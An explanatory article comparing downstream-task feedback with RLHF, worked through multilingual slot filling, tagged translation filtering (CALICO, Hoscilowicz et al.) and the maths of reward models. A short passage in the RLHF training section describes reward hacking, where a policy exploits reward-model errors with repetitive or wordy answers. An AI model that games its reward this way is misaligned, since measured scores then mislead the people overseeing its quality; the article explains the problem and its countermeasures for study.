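# Downstream task performance as feedback on language model outputs, compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

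## Background: slot filling, model outputs and feedback

Much of the text a language model writes goes to another program before it reaches a person, if it reaches one at all. For example, a translated sentence may become training data for a voice assistant, and a reworded question may go to a search engine. The task an output is used for is its *downstream task*, and how well the output performs there is evidence of its quality. Developers can use that evidence as automatic feedback to discard a failed output and request another, pick the best of several, or train the model.

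In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the more familiar approach, a model learns to produce outputs that human judges prefer. Human feedback and downstream task performance differ in cost, reliability and the errors they can reveal. Slot filling, in which a voice assistant picks out the details of a request, is a convenient task for comparing them because the right answer is usually clear.

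### One request and its labels

Given the request "book a flight from Boston to Denver on Monday", an assistant has to identify the *intent*, which is what the user wants (to book a flight), and the *slots*, which carry the details: a departure city (Boston), a destination (Denver) and a day (Monday). *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding*, a survey of the field by Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025), describes the usual notation, which gives every word one label. B marks the beginning of a slot, I a further word inside it, and O a word outside any slot.

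| book | a | flight | from | Boston | to | Denver | on | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | O | B-from | O | B-to | O | B-day |

If the destination were San Francisco, "San" would carry B-to and "Francisco" I-to.

Assistants built on large language models do much the same work in another format. In *MASSIVE-Agents*, Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues (2025) converted a large collection of labelled requests into function calls, the short commands a model uses to operate other software. Intents became function names and slots became arguments, so the Boston request would become something like `flight.book(from="Boston", to="Denver", day="Monday")`.

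### Two scores

*Slot F1* is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of predicted slots that are correct, and recall is the share of true slots that the system found. F1 is low if either of them is low. In Wu and colleagues' definition, a predicted slot is correct only if it matches the true one exactly, so "Francisco" for "San Francisco" is incorrect. *Overall accuracy* is the share of test sentences for which the intent and every slot are correct.

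Suppose a system handles four requests like this:

| Request | True slots | Predicted slots | Correct slots | Intent | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book a flight from Boston to Denver on Monday | 3 | 3 | 3 | right | right |
| show flights from Atlanta on American | 2 | 2 | 2 | wrong (fares) | wrong |
| find a flight to Dallas on Friday morning | 3 | 2 (no "morning") | 2 | right | wrong |
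| list flights from Denver to San Francisco | 2 | 2 (one is "Francisco") | 1 | right | wrong |

Eight of the nine predicted slots are correct, so precision is 88.9%. There are ten true slots, so recall is 80% and slot F1 is 84.2%. Overall accuracy is 25%, because only the first user gets what they asked for.

Most of the gap arises because F1 gives partial credit and overall accuracy doesn't. Errors also compound within a sentence. If a system got each slot right 96.8% of the time and the intent right 98.5% of the time, with independent errors, it would get 89.3% of three-slot requests entirely right (0.968³ × 0.985). Those two rates are the slot F1 and intent accuracy that Wu and colleagues list for the best system on ATIS, a standard set of English air-travel requests. Its overall accuracy is also 89.3%. The exact match is a coincidence, since F1 is not a per-slot probability and requests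 vary in length. But errors do compound, and the effect is larger in longer requests. On MixATIS, which joins ATIS requests with "and", the best system has a slot F1 of 91.7% and an overall accuracy of 66.7%.

In practice, overall accuracy is a harsher measure than F1 and closer to what users experience, though it isn't always lower. A sentence with no slots can raise it without changing F1, and a system whose mistakes all fell in one long sentence could score better on it than on F1. In *Large Language Models for Expansion of Spoken Language Understanding Systems*, Hoscilowicz, Pawlowski and colleagues (2024) describe a system that translates labelled requests and redoes the translations that fail a simple check. They call overall accuracy the most important metric for production because the device performs the proper action only when the intent and all the slots are right.

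### Labels in other languages

An assistant learns slot filling from labelled sentences, and it does much better when it has some in each language it serves. The best evidence comes from *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022), the collection that Kulkarni and colleagues later converted. It contains a million requests to a virtual assistant in 51 languages (counting Mandarin twice, once for each script), with 60 intents and 55 slot types. The same requests appear in every language. A multilingual model trained on the full training set averaged 66.6% exact match accuracy (another name for overall accuracy). The same model trained on English alone averaged 34.7% on the other languages. Accuracy on Japanese dropped from 58.3% to 9.4%, though the researchers attributed much of that drop to how they had split Japanese text into single characters.

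Those models were small by current standards, but larger ones had not closed the gap between languages by 2025. Kulkarni and colleagues tested 21 larger models on the function-call version, without training them on the task. The best produced an entirely correct call 34.05% of the time on average, with 57.37% in English and 6.81% in Amharic. Choosing the function was much easier. One model picked the right function for 86.61% of requests but got the whole call right for 27.06%, the same kind of gap as in the toy example. The test was strict about the wording of arguments, and its newest model dates from April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's systems perform. The shortage of data has lasted longer, and *English is Not All You Need* (2026) describes most datasets for tool use as centred on English and introduces a new one in 11 languages.

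The obvious remedy is to translate the English sentences, but the labels have to move with the words. A natural German version of the running request is "Buche für Montag einen Flug von Boston nach Denver", which has nine words, like the English, but in a different order. Copying the English labels position by position would label "Flug" (flight) as the departure city, Boston as the destination and Denver as the day.

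German is a mild case compared with some other languages. *End-to-End Slot Alignment and Recognition for Cross-Lingual NLU* (Xu, Haider and Mansour, 2020) shows one request, "show departures from atlanta for american", in nine languages. The city comes before the airline in English and after it in Chinese and Hindi. In Turkish, "from" is a suffix on the city's name, so someone has to decide whether the slot includes the suffix. Japanese is written without spaces between words, so someone also has to decide what unit a label should attach to.

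Older systems translated the sentence first, then used a statistical tool to guess which word matched which, and copied the labels along those links. As Xu and colleagues point out, the quality of the final assistant depends heavily on that step. A newer approach marks the slots before translation and relies on the translation model to keep each pair of tags around the right words:

`book a flight from <a>Boston</a> to <b>Denver</b> on <c>Monday</c>`

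The letters carry no meaning of their own. Whatever the model puts between the *b* tags in German inherits the label "destination".

Human translators can avoid the problem by labelling as they translate. Xu and colleagues used this method to build MultiATIS++, which extends ATIS to nine languages. Professional translators translated each sentence into six new languages and tagged the matching segments, and a third party checked the results in several rounds until it found no more errors. Hindi and Turkish came from an earlier dataset. MultiATIS++ has 37,084 sentences for training and development and 7,859 for testing, with up to 18 intents and 84 slot types per language. Coverage is uneven, with 4,488 training sentences in German and 578 in Turkish. A model trained only on the Turkish sentences reached a slot F1 of 75.21%, compared with 95.57% for one trained only on the English sentences.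 Adding the other languages' training data raised the Turkish score to 86.04%.

MASSIVE used more workers, five for each request. One translated each slot value, replaced it with a local equivalent (such as a song better known in that country) or left it unchanged. A second translated the rest of the sentence, and three more judged its meaning, labels, grammar and spelling. Even so, the human labels used as the standard for slot filling are imperfect. Kulkarni and colleagues checked the English test requests by hand, keeping 1,978 and discarding 933, some because labels were missing or wrong and others because the requests were ambiguous or did not suit the new format.

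### How a model produces an output, and how training changes it

If a language model does the translating instead, it produces the translation piece by piece. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

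In their example, the next word after "So long and thanks for" might be "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 or "that" with 0.08. Two independent draws from those four agree only about a third of the time (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33). Once they differ, the model predicts every later token from a different text, so the same prompt can lead to quite different outputs. Translation leaves less choice for most words, but outputs can still vary. "Für Montag" can come early or late in the German sentence, and one sample may drop a tag that another keeps.

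Developers control the spread with a setting called *temperature*. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, shows the effect on those four words. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the output never varies, but in commercial services it still does. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to server load. The number of requests that a server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and the rounding errors change with the order.

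Drawing another sample, rewriting the prompt or adding examples to it does not change the model. Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever a model learns from its prompt is lost when the conversation ends. *Fine-tuning* changes the model by continuing its training on new examples, which adjusts the *weights*, the numbers inside the network that determine its probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and the adjustment makes the tokens of that response more probable after that instruction.

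Hoscilowicz and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter translation model on tagged sentence pairs from MASSIVE. They then used it to translate the English training sentences of MultiATIS++ and trained an assistant on the translations. The assistant's overall accuracy averaged 62.18% over eight languages, compared with 36.66% when the translations came from the original model.

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to supply the good response. Reinforcement learning can make do with a score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes its core as a loop: observe a state, choose an action, receive a reward, update the policy. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the output. The *policy* is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over outputs, and the *reward* is a number that rates the output. The *update* is a small change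 to the weights that makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Written out, training tries to raise the average reward

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y for prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward for that output, and the sum runs over all possible outputs.

Suppose the policy translates the Boston request with all three tag pairs intact 40% of the time, and the reward is 1 for an intact translation and 0 for any other. The average reward is then 0.4. An update shifts probability toward the intact translations, and if they now come up half the time, the average rises to 0.5. Whether the German is natural or Boston is still the departure city affects the update only if it affects the reward.

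In RLHF, that number comes from a second model, the reward model, which stands in for human judges, as the book's chapter *Reinforcement learning* explains. For the Boston request, a program could instead produce the number by counting the tags, or a developer could train an assistant on the German sentences and check whether it books the right flights.

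## What counts as feedback from a downstream task

"Feedback from the downstream task" could describe any of three methods, which need different data and catch different mistakes, so it helps to name them separately. A developer can count the tags in a German sentence, which takes a fraction of a second and requires no assistant. They can train an assistant on thousands of German sentences, which takes far longer and yields one score for all of them. Or they can give a single sentence to an assistant that already works in German and see whether it finds the intended slots.

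A *consistency check* tests a formal property of one output, such as whether it has as many tags as its source. An *agreement check* gives one output to a downstream model and tests whether the model returns the intended labels or answer. *Aggregate task performance* is a downstream system's score on a test set after the system has used or trained on many outputs.

| | Consistency check | Agreement check | Aggregate task performance |
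|---|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The form of the output | A downstream model's response to the output | A downstream system's score on a test set |
| Labelled data it needs | None, apart from the tags already in the source | The intended answer for each input, and data to train the downstream model | A labelled test set, and training data, which the outputs themselves may supply |
| What it judges | One output | One output | A whole set of outputs |

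Suppose a model produces three translations of the Boston request:

1. `Buche für <c>Montag</c> einen Flug von <a>Boston</a> nach <b>Denver</b>`
2. `Buche für Montag einen Flug von <a>Boston</a> nach <b>Denver</b>`
3. `Buche für <c>Montag</c> einen Flug von <b>Boston</b> nach <a>Denver</a>`

The first is correct, the second is missing the tags around the day, and the third has the two cities' tags swapped. Counting tags catches only the missing pair. An assistant that understands German would also catch the swap, because it would label Boston as the departure city while the tags mark it as the destination. Aggregate task performance can't be used to judge any of the three individually. If the translator often swapped cities, an assistant trained on its work would book flights in the wrong direction and its test score would drop, but the developer couldn't tell from the score alone which sentences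 to fix.

### Consistency checks

In *Frustratingly Easy Label Projection for Cross-lingual Transfer*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied marking words before translation across 57 languages. They measured the *projection rate*, the percentage of examples in which the translation has the same number and type of markers as the source. The rate is useful for spotting a bad choice of marker. For example, on one question-answering dataset, it was only 53% for quotation marks in Russian, because translation systems tend to replace them with the Russian «».

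The projection rate is a poor guide to how well the finished system will work. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model to preserve square brackets and used it to translate training data for a system that finds names in African languages. The projection rate rose from 87.0% to 93.7%, but the system's F1 rose only from 62.6 to 62.9. With a simpler rule for matching labels to brackets, the projection rate rose by the same 6.7 points, but F1 fell from 62.6 to 62.3.

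In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues discarded every sentence whose number of annotations changed in translation. When a filter removes the failures, a higher projection rate may do little more than add some training data.

Markers can also be preserved but placed around the wrong words, or around a bad translation of the right ones. D K, Biemann and Hatzel (2026) point out in *Just Use XML* that the projection rate measures only whether the markers exist, not whether the labels are accurate. They trained a translation model to preserve tags, checked 137 labels in its German output by hand, and found that 118 (86%) were correct.

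### Agreement checks

An agreement check needs a downstream model that already works. Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, had one because they translated from the user's language into English, where good task models exist. In one example, a Chinese user asks whether Cambridge has any Jamaican food. The translation is "Does Cambridge have a good meal in Jamaica?", and the assistant treats Jamaica as a place to search rather than a cuisine.

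They ran this check on three tasks: tracking the slots in a conversation, answering questions about a paragraph, and turning flight requests into database queries. The flight requests came from a version of MultiATIS++ that pairs each request with a correct query. A translation passed if the model's query for it returned the same database results as the correct query.

A failure could come from the task model rather than the translator, so Moghe and colleagues kept only the requests that the model handled correctly in the original English. If it finds the right flights for "book a flight from Boston to Denver on Monday" but not for an English translation of the German version, the change of wording must be responsible. They count every such case as a translation error, which goes a little too far, because "Get me on a plane from Boston to Denver on Monday" may be a good translation that the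 model handles badly.

An ordinary translation score, which needs no task model, is a separate measurement and a weak substitute for an agreement check on individual sentences. Some of these scores measure how closely a translation resembles a human one, and others predict the rating a human would give it. Moghe and colleagues compared nine of them with the pass-or-fail results across 39 language pairs. No score had an average correlation above 0.26 with the outcome on any task, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

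The check is harder to arrange when the translations are meant to be training data. Checking German sentences this way requires an assistant that understands German, and the developer is translating sentences because no good German assistant exists yet.

### Aggregate task performance

Aggregate task performance is closest to what developers care about, but it is hard to trace to particular outputs. In Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, seven copies of a language model play a variant of the board game Diplomacy. Some write in English and the others in German, French or Arabic, and a translation model carries messages between the groups. Each game has 60 rounds of messages. At the end, the researchers count the points that players have earned and the orders that failed, for instance because two players tried to move to the same place.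 Both counts depend on every message in the game.

Researchers can recover some of the detail if they have enough games. Mohammed and colleagues measured how particular translation errors in the messages of 75 games correlated with the results. Games in which the translator more often turned "disarmament" into its opposite tended to have more failed orders (a correlation of 0.32). Adding a preface such as "sure, here is the translation" had almost no correlation with failed orders (0.03). An automatic translation score showed almost the reverse, with a correlation of −0.93 for the prefaces and 0.08 for the disarmament error. These are correlations over a small number of games, but they fit Moghe and colleagues' finding for single sentences.

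Aggregate scores can also hide real differences between sets of outputs. D K and colleagues compared their translation model with one built by Chen and colleagues. Across six languages, D K's model placed labels more accurately, scoring 79.9 against 76.5 when they compared the labels with those in a parallel dataset. Yet question-answering systems trained on the two models' translations had the same average F1, 66.1. For finding names, the difference was large, 76.7 against 62.5. The effect of better labels on the final score evidently depends on the task.

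### The tag-count loop

Hoscilowicz and colleagues blur these distinctions when they describe their system as an "effective use of downstream task output to refine LLM-based translations". Each time the fine-tuned model translated a tagged sentence, a program compared the number of tags in the translation with the number in its source. If the numbers differed, the model translated the sentence again, several times if necessary.

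That is a consistency check. The tags matter to slot filling, since an assistant trained on a sentence that has lost one will learn the wrong thing, but the loop did not include an assistant. The researchers trained one only after the translations were finished, and measured its overall accuracy, intent accuracy and slot F1 on the human-made test sets. They did not use those scores to decide which translations to redo. Samsung's *MT-LLM-NLU*, the project's code repository, lists the steps in the same order: fine-tune the translator, translate the sentences, prepare the training data, then train and evaluate the assistant.

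The new system still averaged 62.18% overall accuracy, compared with 53.00% for the best earlier method, FC-MTLF, which trains the assistant on a translation task alongside its own. It was ahead in every language except Portuguese, where the translator tended to include prepositions in the slots. A later version by Hościłowicz, Pawlowski and Skorupa, in the journal *Poznań Studies in Contemporary Linguistics*, gives the same 62.18% but compares it with a stronger method, HC2L, at 55.11%, which reduces the lead from 9.2 points to 7.1.

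Fine-tuning the translator raised the average from 36.66%, but two languages account for much of that gain. The original model's translations produced an assistant with 0.90% accuracy in Japanese and 0.56% in Turkish. Over the other six languages, fine-tuning raised the average from 48.6% to 65.1%, so the typical gain is closer to 16 points than 25.

None of these figures isolates the effect of counting tags. Hoscilowicz and colleagues did not report an *ablation* (a second run with the loop switched off and everything else unchanged) or how many translations failed the count. The loop may have been essential if the fine-tuned model often dropped tags, but it made little difference if the model nearly always kept them.

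The final score depends on the assistant as well as the translations. Hoscilowicz and colleagues also used their translated data to train a 5-megabyte assistant, small enough for a phone or a television. Its overall accuracy averaged 22.06%, compared with 5.31% for an earlier method with a model of similar size. A figure such as 62.18% therefore doesn't measure the quality of the translations alone.

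In their conclusion, the researchers suggest that adding RLHF, with feedback from users and experts, could address subtleties of language and intent that the automatic loop misses. An agreement check would be a smaller step in the same direction, and a group at Amazon had already done part of such a check.

### From LINGUIST to CALICO

In *LINGUIST*, Rosenbaum, Soltan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 5-billion-parameter model to write labelled requests to a given specification. To produce German training data for MultiATIS++, they used a commercial system to translate the slot values separately from the surrounding sentences. They then gave the model the intent, the slot labels, the translated values and English examples, and it wrote ten German requests.

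The researchers kept the request with the lowest *perplexity*, which is roughly the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Perplexity is not feedback from a downstream task, because it comes entirely from the model that wrote the text. They then ran a limited agreement check by giving the German request to an assistant trained only on English. If it returned the wrong intent, they replaced the request with an English one that had the right intent.

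The check covered only the intent, so a request with Boston and Denver swapped would have passed. Checking the slots too would probably have rejected many good sentences, because the assistant doing the check was trained on English alone. Across the six other languages in the study, it got 92.16% of intents right, but its slot F1 was 67.08%, and only 24.52% in Japanese. Even with the limited check, the final assistant's slot F1 averaged 83.98%, about four points better than the best result Xu and colleagues had obtained by translating first and aligning the labels afterwards. Its intent accuracy, 95.06%, was about the same as theirs.

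The successor to this system extended the check to slots. Rosenbaum, Kharazmi and colleagues (2024), in *CALICO*, also had the model translate the slot values inside the sentence, where the context helps, or replace them with local ones, such as Hamburg for Denver. The procedure works like this:

1. The model writes eight versions of each English request in the target language.
2. A program discards versions that have missing or extra brackets around the slots.
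3. An assistant reads what remains, and the program discards versions whose intent comes out wrong. If none of the eight is valid, the English original takes their place.
4. The program picks one surviving version of each request at random, and the researchers train a new assistant on these together with the English data.
5. The new assistant labels the candidate versions. The program discards any whose intent or slots differ from the ones in the prompt, and picks again at random from the rest.
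6. The researchers retrain the assistant on the new selection and repeat the filtering until performance stops improving. In their experiments that took two rounds.

With no good German assistant available, the procedure builds a rough one from sentences that have passed only the bracket and intent filters, and then improves it. It uses all three sorts of feedback. The bracket filter is a consistency check, the comparisons of intents and slots are agreement checks, and the decision to stop depends on aggregate task performance.

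On average, 98.5% of the output passed the bracket filter, and 89.4% of what remained passed the intent filter. This left an average of about 530 of the 4,488 requests per language in English. For Japanese, nearly 1,100 stayed in English.

Unlike Hoscilowicz and colleagues, the CALICO researchers did run an ablation. They compared the iterative filter with simply choosing the version with the lowest perplexity. On the original MultiATIS++ test set, the results were as follows (all in per cent):

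| Language | Slot F1, no filter | Slot F1, filter | Intent accuracy, no filter | Intent accuracy, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87.47 | 87.68 | 97.10 | 97.10 |
| Spanish | 86.81 | 88.32 | 97.32 | 97.77 |
| French | 85.71 | 86.59 | 97.88 | 97.66 |
| Hindi | 76.92 | 76.32 | 92.41 | 95.31 |
| Japanese | 88.43 | 90.71 | 94.48 | 96.85 |
| Portuguese | 81.90 | 83.83 | 95.98 | 97.10 |
| Average | 84.54 | 85.58 | 95.86 | 96.96 |

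The filter raised average intent accuracy and average slot F1 by about a point each. Intent accuracy rose above the 96.65% of an assistant trained on human translations, with most of the gain coming from Hindi and Japanese. Training on human translations gave an average slot F1 of 91.84%, and the filter closed about a seventh of the gap to that score. Hindi slot F1 fell by 0.6 points, even though Hindi intent accuracy rose by almost three. I would not read much into that drop, since there are no figures for how much scores vary between training runs, but the averages also held up on a second test set with local city and airline names.

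A one-point gain seems modest for a check of every slot. One likely reason is that the assistant was trained on output from the same model it then had to check. The assistant will tend to disagree with an occasional mistake, because most of the training sentences contradict it, but if the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, the assistant learns the mistake and agrees. An independent assistant would not have this weakness, but it would need German data from another source.

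Filtering changed only which of the model's sentences the researchers used, so the model itself stayed the same. They proposed a reward model and reinforcement learning as a next step, much as Hoscilowicz and colleagues proposed RLHF.

### Harder cases

Translation for slot filling is a convenient case because the output is clearly separate from its later use. In other settings the boundary between them is less obvious, and it helps to ask what happens to the output after the model writes it.

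**Unit tests.** A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If a language model wrote the program, this is an agreement check. The downstream task is running the program, so the computer takes the place of the assistant and the expected results take the place of the intended slots. Moghe and colleagues' database queries work the same way. Testing only whether the program compiles is a consistency check, since a program can compile and still compute the wrong thing. If a company installed the new code, the share of its bookings that then went through would be aggregate task performance.

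Whether a language model judge provides downstream task feedback depends on what the developer asks it. If the developer asks it to find the departure city in a German translation, and a program compares its answer with "Boston", the judge is doing the downstream task and the result is an agreement check. If the developer asks it to rate how natural or accurate the translation is from one to ten, the judge isn't using the translation for a task. It is giving an opinion in place of a human reader, which makes it closer to the reward model in RLHF.

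Gupta and Joshi (2026) make a similar distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of the checkers that supply rewards in reinforcement learning. They sort these into programs that compare a final answer with a reference, programs that execute the output, and models that judge a response against a reference. All three depend on a trusted answer or test. They separately treat judges that score a response against a list of criteria, which don't need a trusted answer or test.

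A language model's answers to a downstream task don't always provide a usable check. Besides their Diplomacy games, Mohammed and colleagues ran an experiment in which the task was to count the people in a short translated story. Every story had one person in it, but a translation that switched from "her" to "his" could make it seem to have two. The language models they tried gave different counts depending on the wording of the prompt and whether it asked for an explanation, so the researchers asked native speakers to count instead. This has the structure of an agreement check, with a person in place of the downstream model. Although it isn't automatic, it differs from a preference judgment because the readers reported what they understood, not how much they liked the translation.

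**A user's click** *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) compared eBay shoppers' clicks with their five-star ratings of translated product titles. The ratings are plainly human feedback on an output, but they were not very informative. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles, they hardly agreed with each other, and their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' ratings.

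The other signal came from searches. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, the site translated it into English and found matching products, and the shopper clicked on one of the titles, which the site had translated into Spanish. The researchers scored the title by how well it matched the words of the query. In their example, the shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), and the title used "cerradura", another word for lock. Only one of the two query words appeared in the title, so it scored 0.5.

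The click is task feedback because the shopper was trying to find a lock, not to assess a translation. It is not an agreement check, because there is no intended answer to compare it with. The shopper may also have clicked because of the photograph or the price, so a single click is best seen as a noisy observation of the task in use. The share of searches that end in a click, measured over many shoppers and translations, is aggregate task performance. The word-matching score is close to a consistency check, since a program tests the words in one title, but it relies on a query that a person wrote for a real purpose. Kreutzer and colleagues found that this score helped improve the translation model, whereas the star ratings gave no significant improvement.

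Nearly every agreement check relies on an answer key written by people. People labelled the slots in MultiATIS++, wrote the correct database queries and chose the expected results of unit tests. Calling this work human feedback would hide how it differs from RLHF, in which people judge the model's outputs themselves. The person who labelled Boston as the departure city did so before any model had translated the sentence, and a program can apply that label to any number of translations.

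Scoring a model's output against an answer key doesn't always involve a downstream task. D K and colleagues measured how accurately their model placed its labels by comparing each label with the matching one in a parallel dataset, and counted it as correct if the two strings were at least 50% similar. This measured the quality of the output directly, without a question-answering system. Scoring a translated sentence against a human translation also measures quality directly.

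Mathematics problems are the hardest case to classify. If the model's output is the final answer, there is no later step, so comparing it with the answer key evaluates both the output and performance on the task. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker supplies the reward, often uses such problems. They fit best with agreement checks, since each output is judged separately against an intended answer. The comparison can still be wrong. For example, if the key gives "1/2", a program that compares answers as text will reject the correct answer "0.5".

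## How RLHF turns human judgments into a reward

An answer key works for flight bookings because each request has one right departure city. Nobody can write a key that covers every good summary, polite refusal or natural German sentence, but most readers can say which of two outputs they prefer, and RLHF builds a reward from those choices.

The modern version of the method comes from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach a simulated robot tricks such as a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. They showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then trained a second model on the answers and used its scores as the reward, because training can take thousands of hours of simulated experience and a person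 could not score every attempt in a reasonable time. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time, and across the experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The result was InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. They worked in three stages:

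1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on good responses that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' outputs from best to worst. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable.

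In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been swapped for one that outputs a single number. The training data contain no such numbers, only choices between pairs. (A ranking of four outputs gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.) The *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952, connects the two:

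P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two outputs, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for A. P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a person prefers A to B, and exp(z) is e raised to the power z. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Take two translations of the Boston request, leaving out the tags:

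- A: "Buche für Montag einen Flug von Boston nach Denver"
- B: "Buche einen Flug von Boston nach Denver auf Montag"

A and B are both understandable, but B is clumsy. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, the model predicts that a reader will prefer A about 69% of the time. Equal scores would mean 50%, and a difference of 3 would mean 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

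To fit the model, developers minimise a loss for each comparison,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where y_c is the output the person chose and y_r is the one they rejected. The loss is small when the model had already scored the chosen output well above the other.

Suppose a reader looks at the two translations and decides that B is better. The model had given that outcome a 31% chance, so the loss is 1.17, compared with 0.37 if the reader had chosen A. Training raises B's score and lowers A's, and the size of the push is proportional to the probability the model had put on the other answer (0.69). With a step size of 0.1, the scores change like this:

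| | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 1.20 | 0.40 | 69% |
| After "B is better" | 1.13 | 0.47 | 66% |
| After "A is better" | 1.23 | 0.37 | 70% |

The surprising label changes the scores more than twice as much as the expected one. If 69 readers out of 100 choose A and 31 choose B, the changes cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the gap stays at 0.8. The fitted gap therefore reflects how divided the readers are. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted preference cannot exceed 95%, however large the gap.

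The table simplifies training, which adjusts the model's weights rather than the two scores directly. A label for B therefore also changes the scores of translations that resemble B, so a limited set of labels can cover outputs that nobody has compared. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and fitted reward models to four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for the labellers they had been fitted to.

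The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a single score means little. In *Rufus-Air*, an account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one reward model to score three public collections of human comparisons. The responses people had rejected in one collection averaged 12.08, while the responses they had chosen in another averaged −4.23. A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't show that a translation is acceptable. An agreement check can fail both translations, whereas comparing two bad ones will usually still produce a winner.

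### Training the policy

Once the reward model exists, it supplies the reward in the training loop described earlier, and training can go on without people. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so training tries to raise

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

averaged over many prompts. The first sum is the average reward from before, with r now standing for the reward model's score. In the second, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, rather than the policy, gives to output y. The starting model is usually the fine-tuned one from the first stage, kept frozen for reference. This second sum is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved. It is zero if the two models are identical. The number β, which the developer chooses, sets the price of moving.

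If a starting model writes only translations A and B, each half the time, the best policy without the penalty writes A every time, because A's reward of 1.2 is higher than B's 0.4. With the penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. In this example, that policy writes A 52% of the time if β is 10, 69% if β is 1, and almost always if β is 0.1.

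Training holds the model back from maximising the reward because the reward model only estimates what people prefer. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model involved outputs from before reinforcement learning. As the policy changes, it produces outputs unlike those the labellers saw, and the reward model may score them wrongly. Training then favours whichever outputs the reward model overrates. This is called *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises while the intended quality stalls or falls. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overly wordy answers that score well but that people judge poor.

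The penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Christiano and colleagues also kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour during training, which stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model but required more labels from people.

Even when people like the new outputs, the model can get worse at other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their models worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including French-to-English translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing some text of the kind GPT-3 was originally trained on into the updates. Without that fix, a developer who looked only at the labellers' preferences would have seen an improvement and missed the decline in translation.

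Most of the rewards in RLHF are computed automatically, just as a tag count is. None of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's last stage came with a human label. An agreement check can't be used on unlabelled prompts, but a reward model can score any output for any prompt, though it may extrapolate badly.

### A judgment made on reading

In the backflip experiment, people watched the robot flip, so they judged the performance itself. A labeller comparing two pieces of text usually sees only the text and has to imagine what happens to it afterwards.

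Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their labellers whether each output was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the output would be used. Toxic text could do damage in a chatbot, for instance, but be useful for training a program that detects toxic text. They switched to narrower questions that labellers could answer from the text alone, such as whether the output contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The labellers also hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what the writers wanted.

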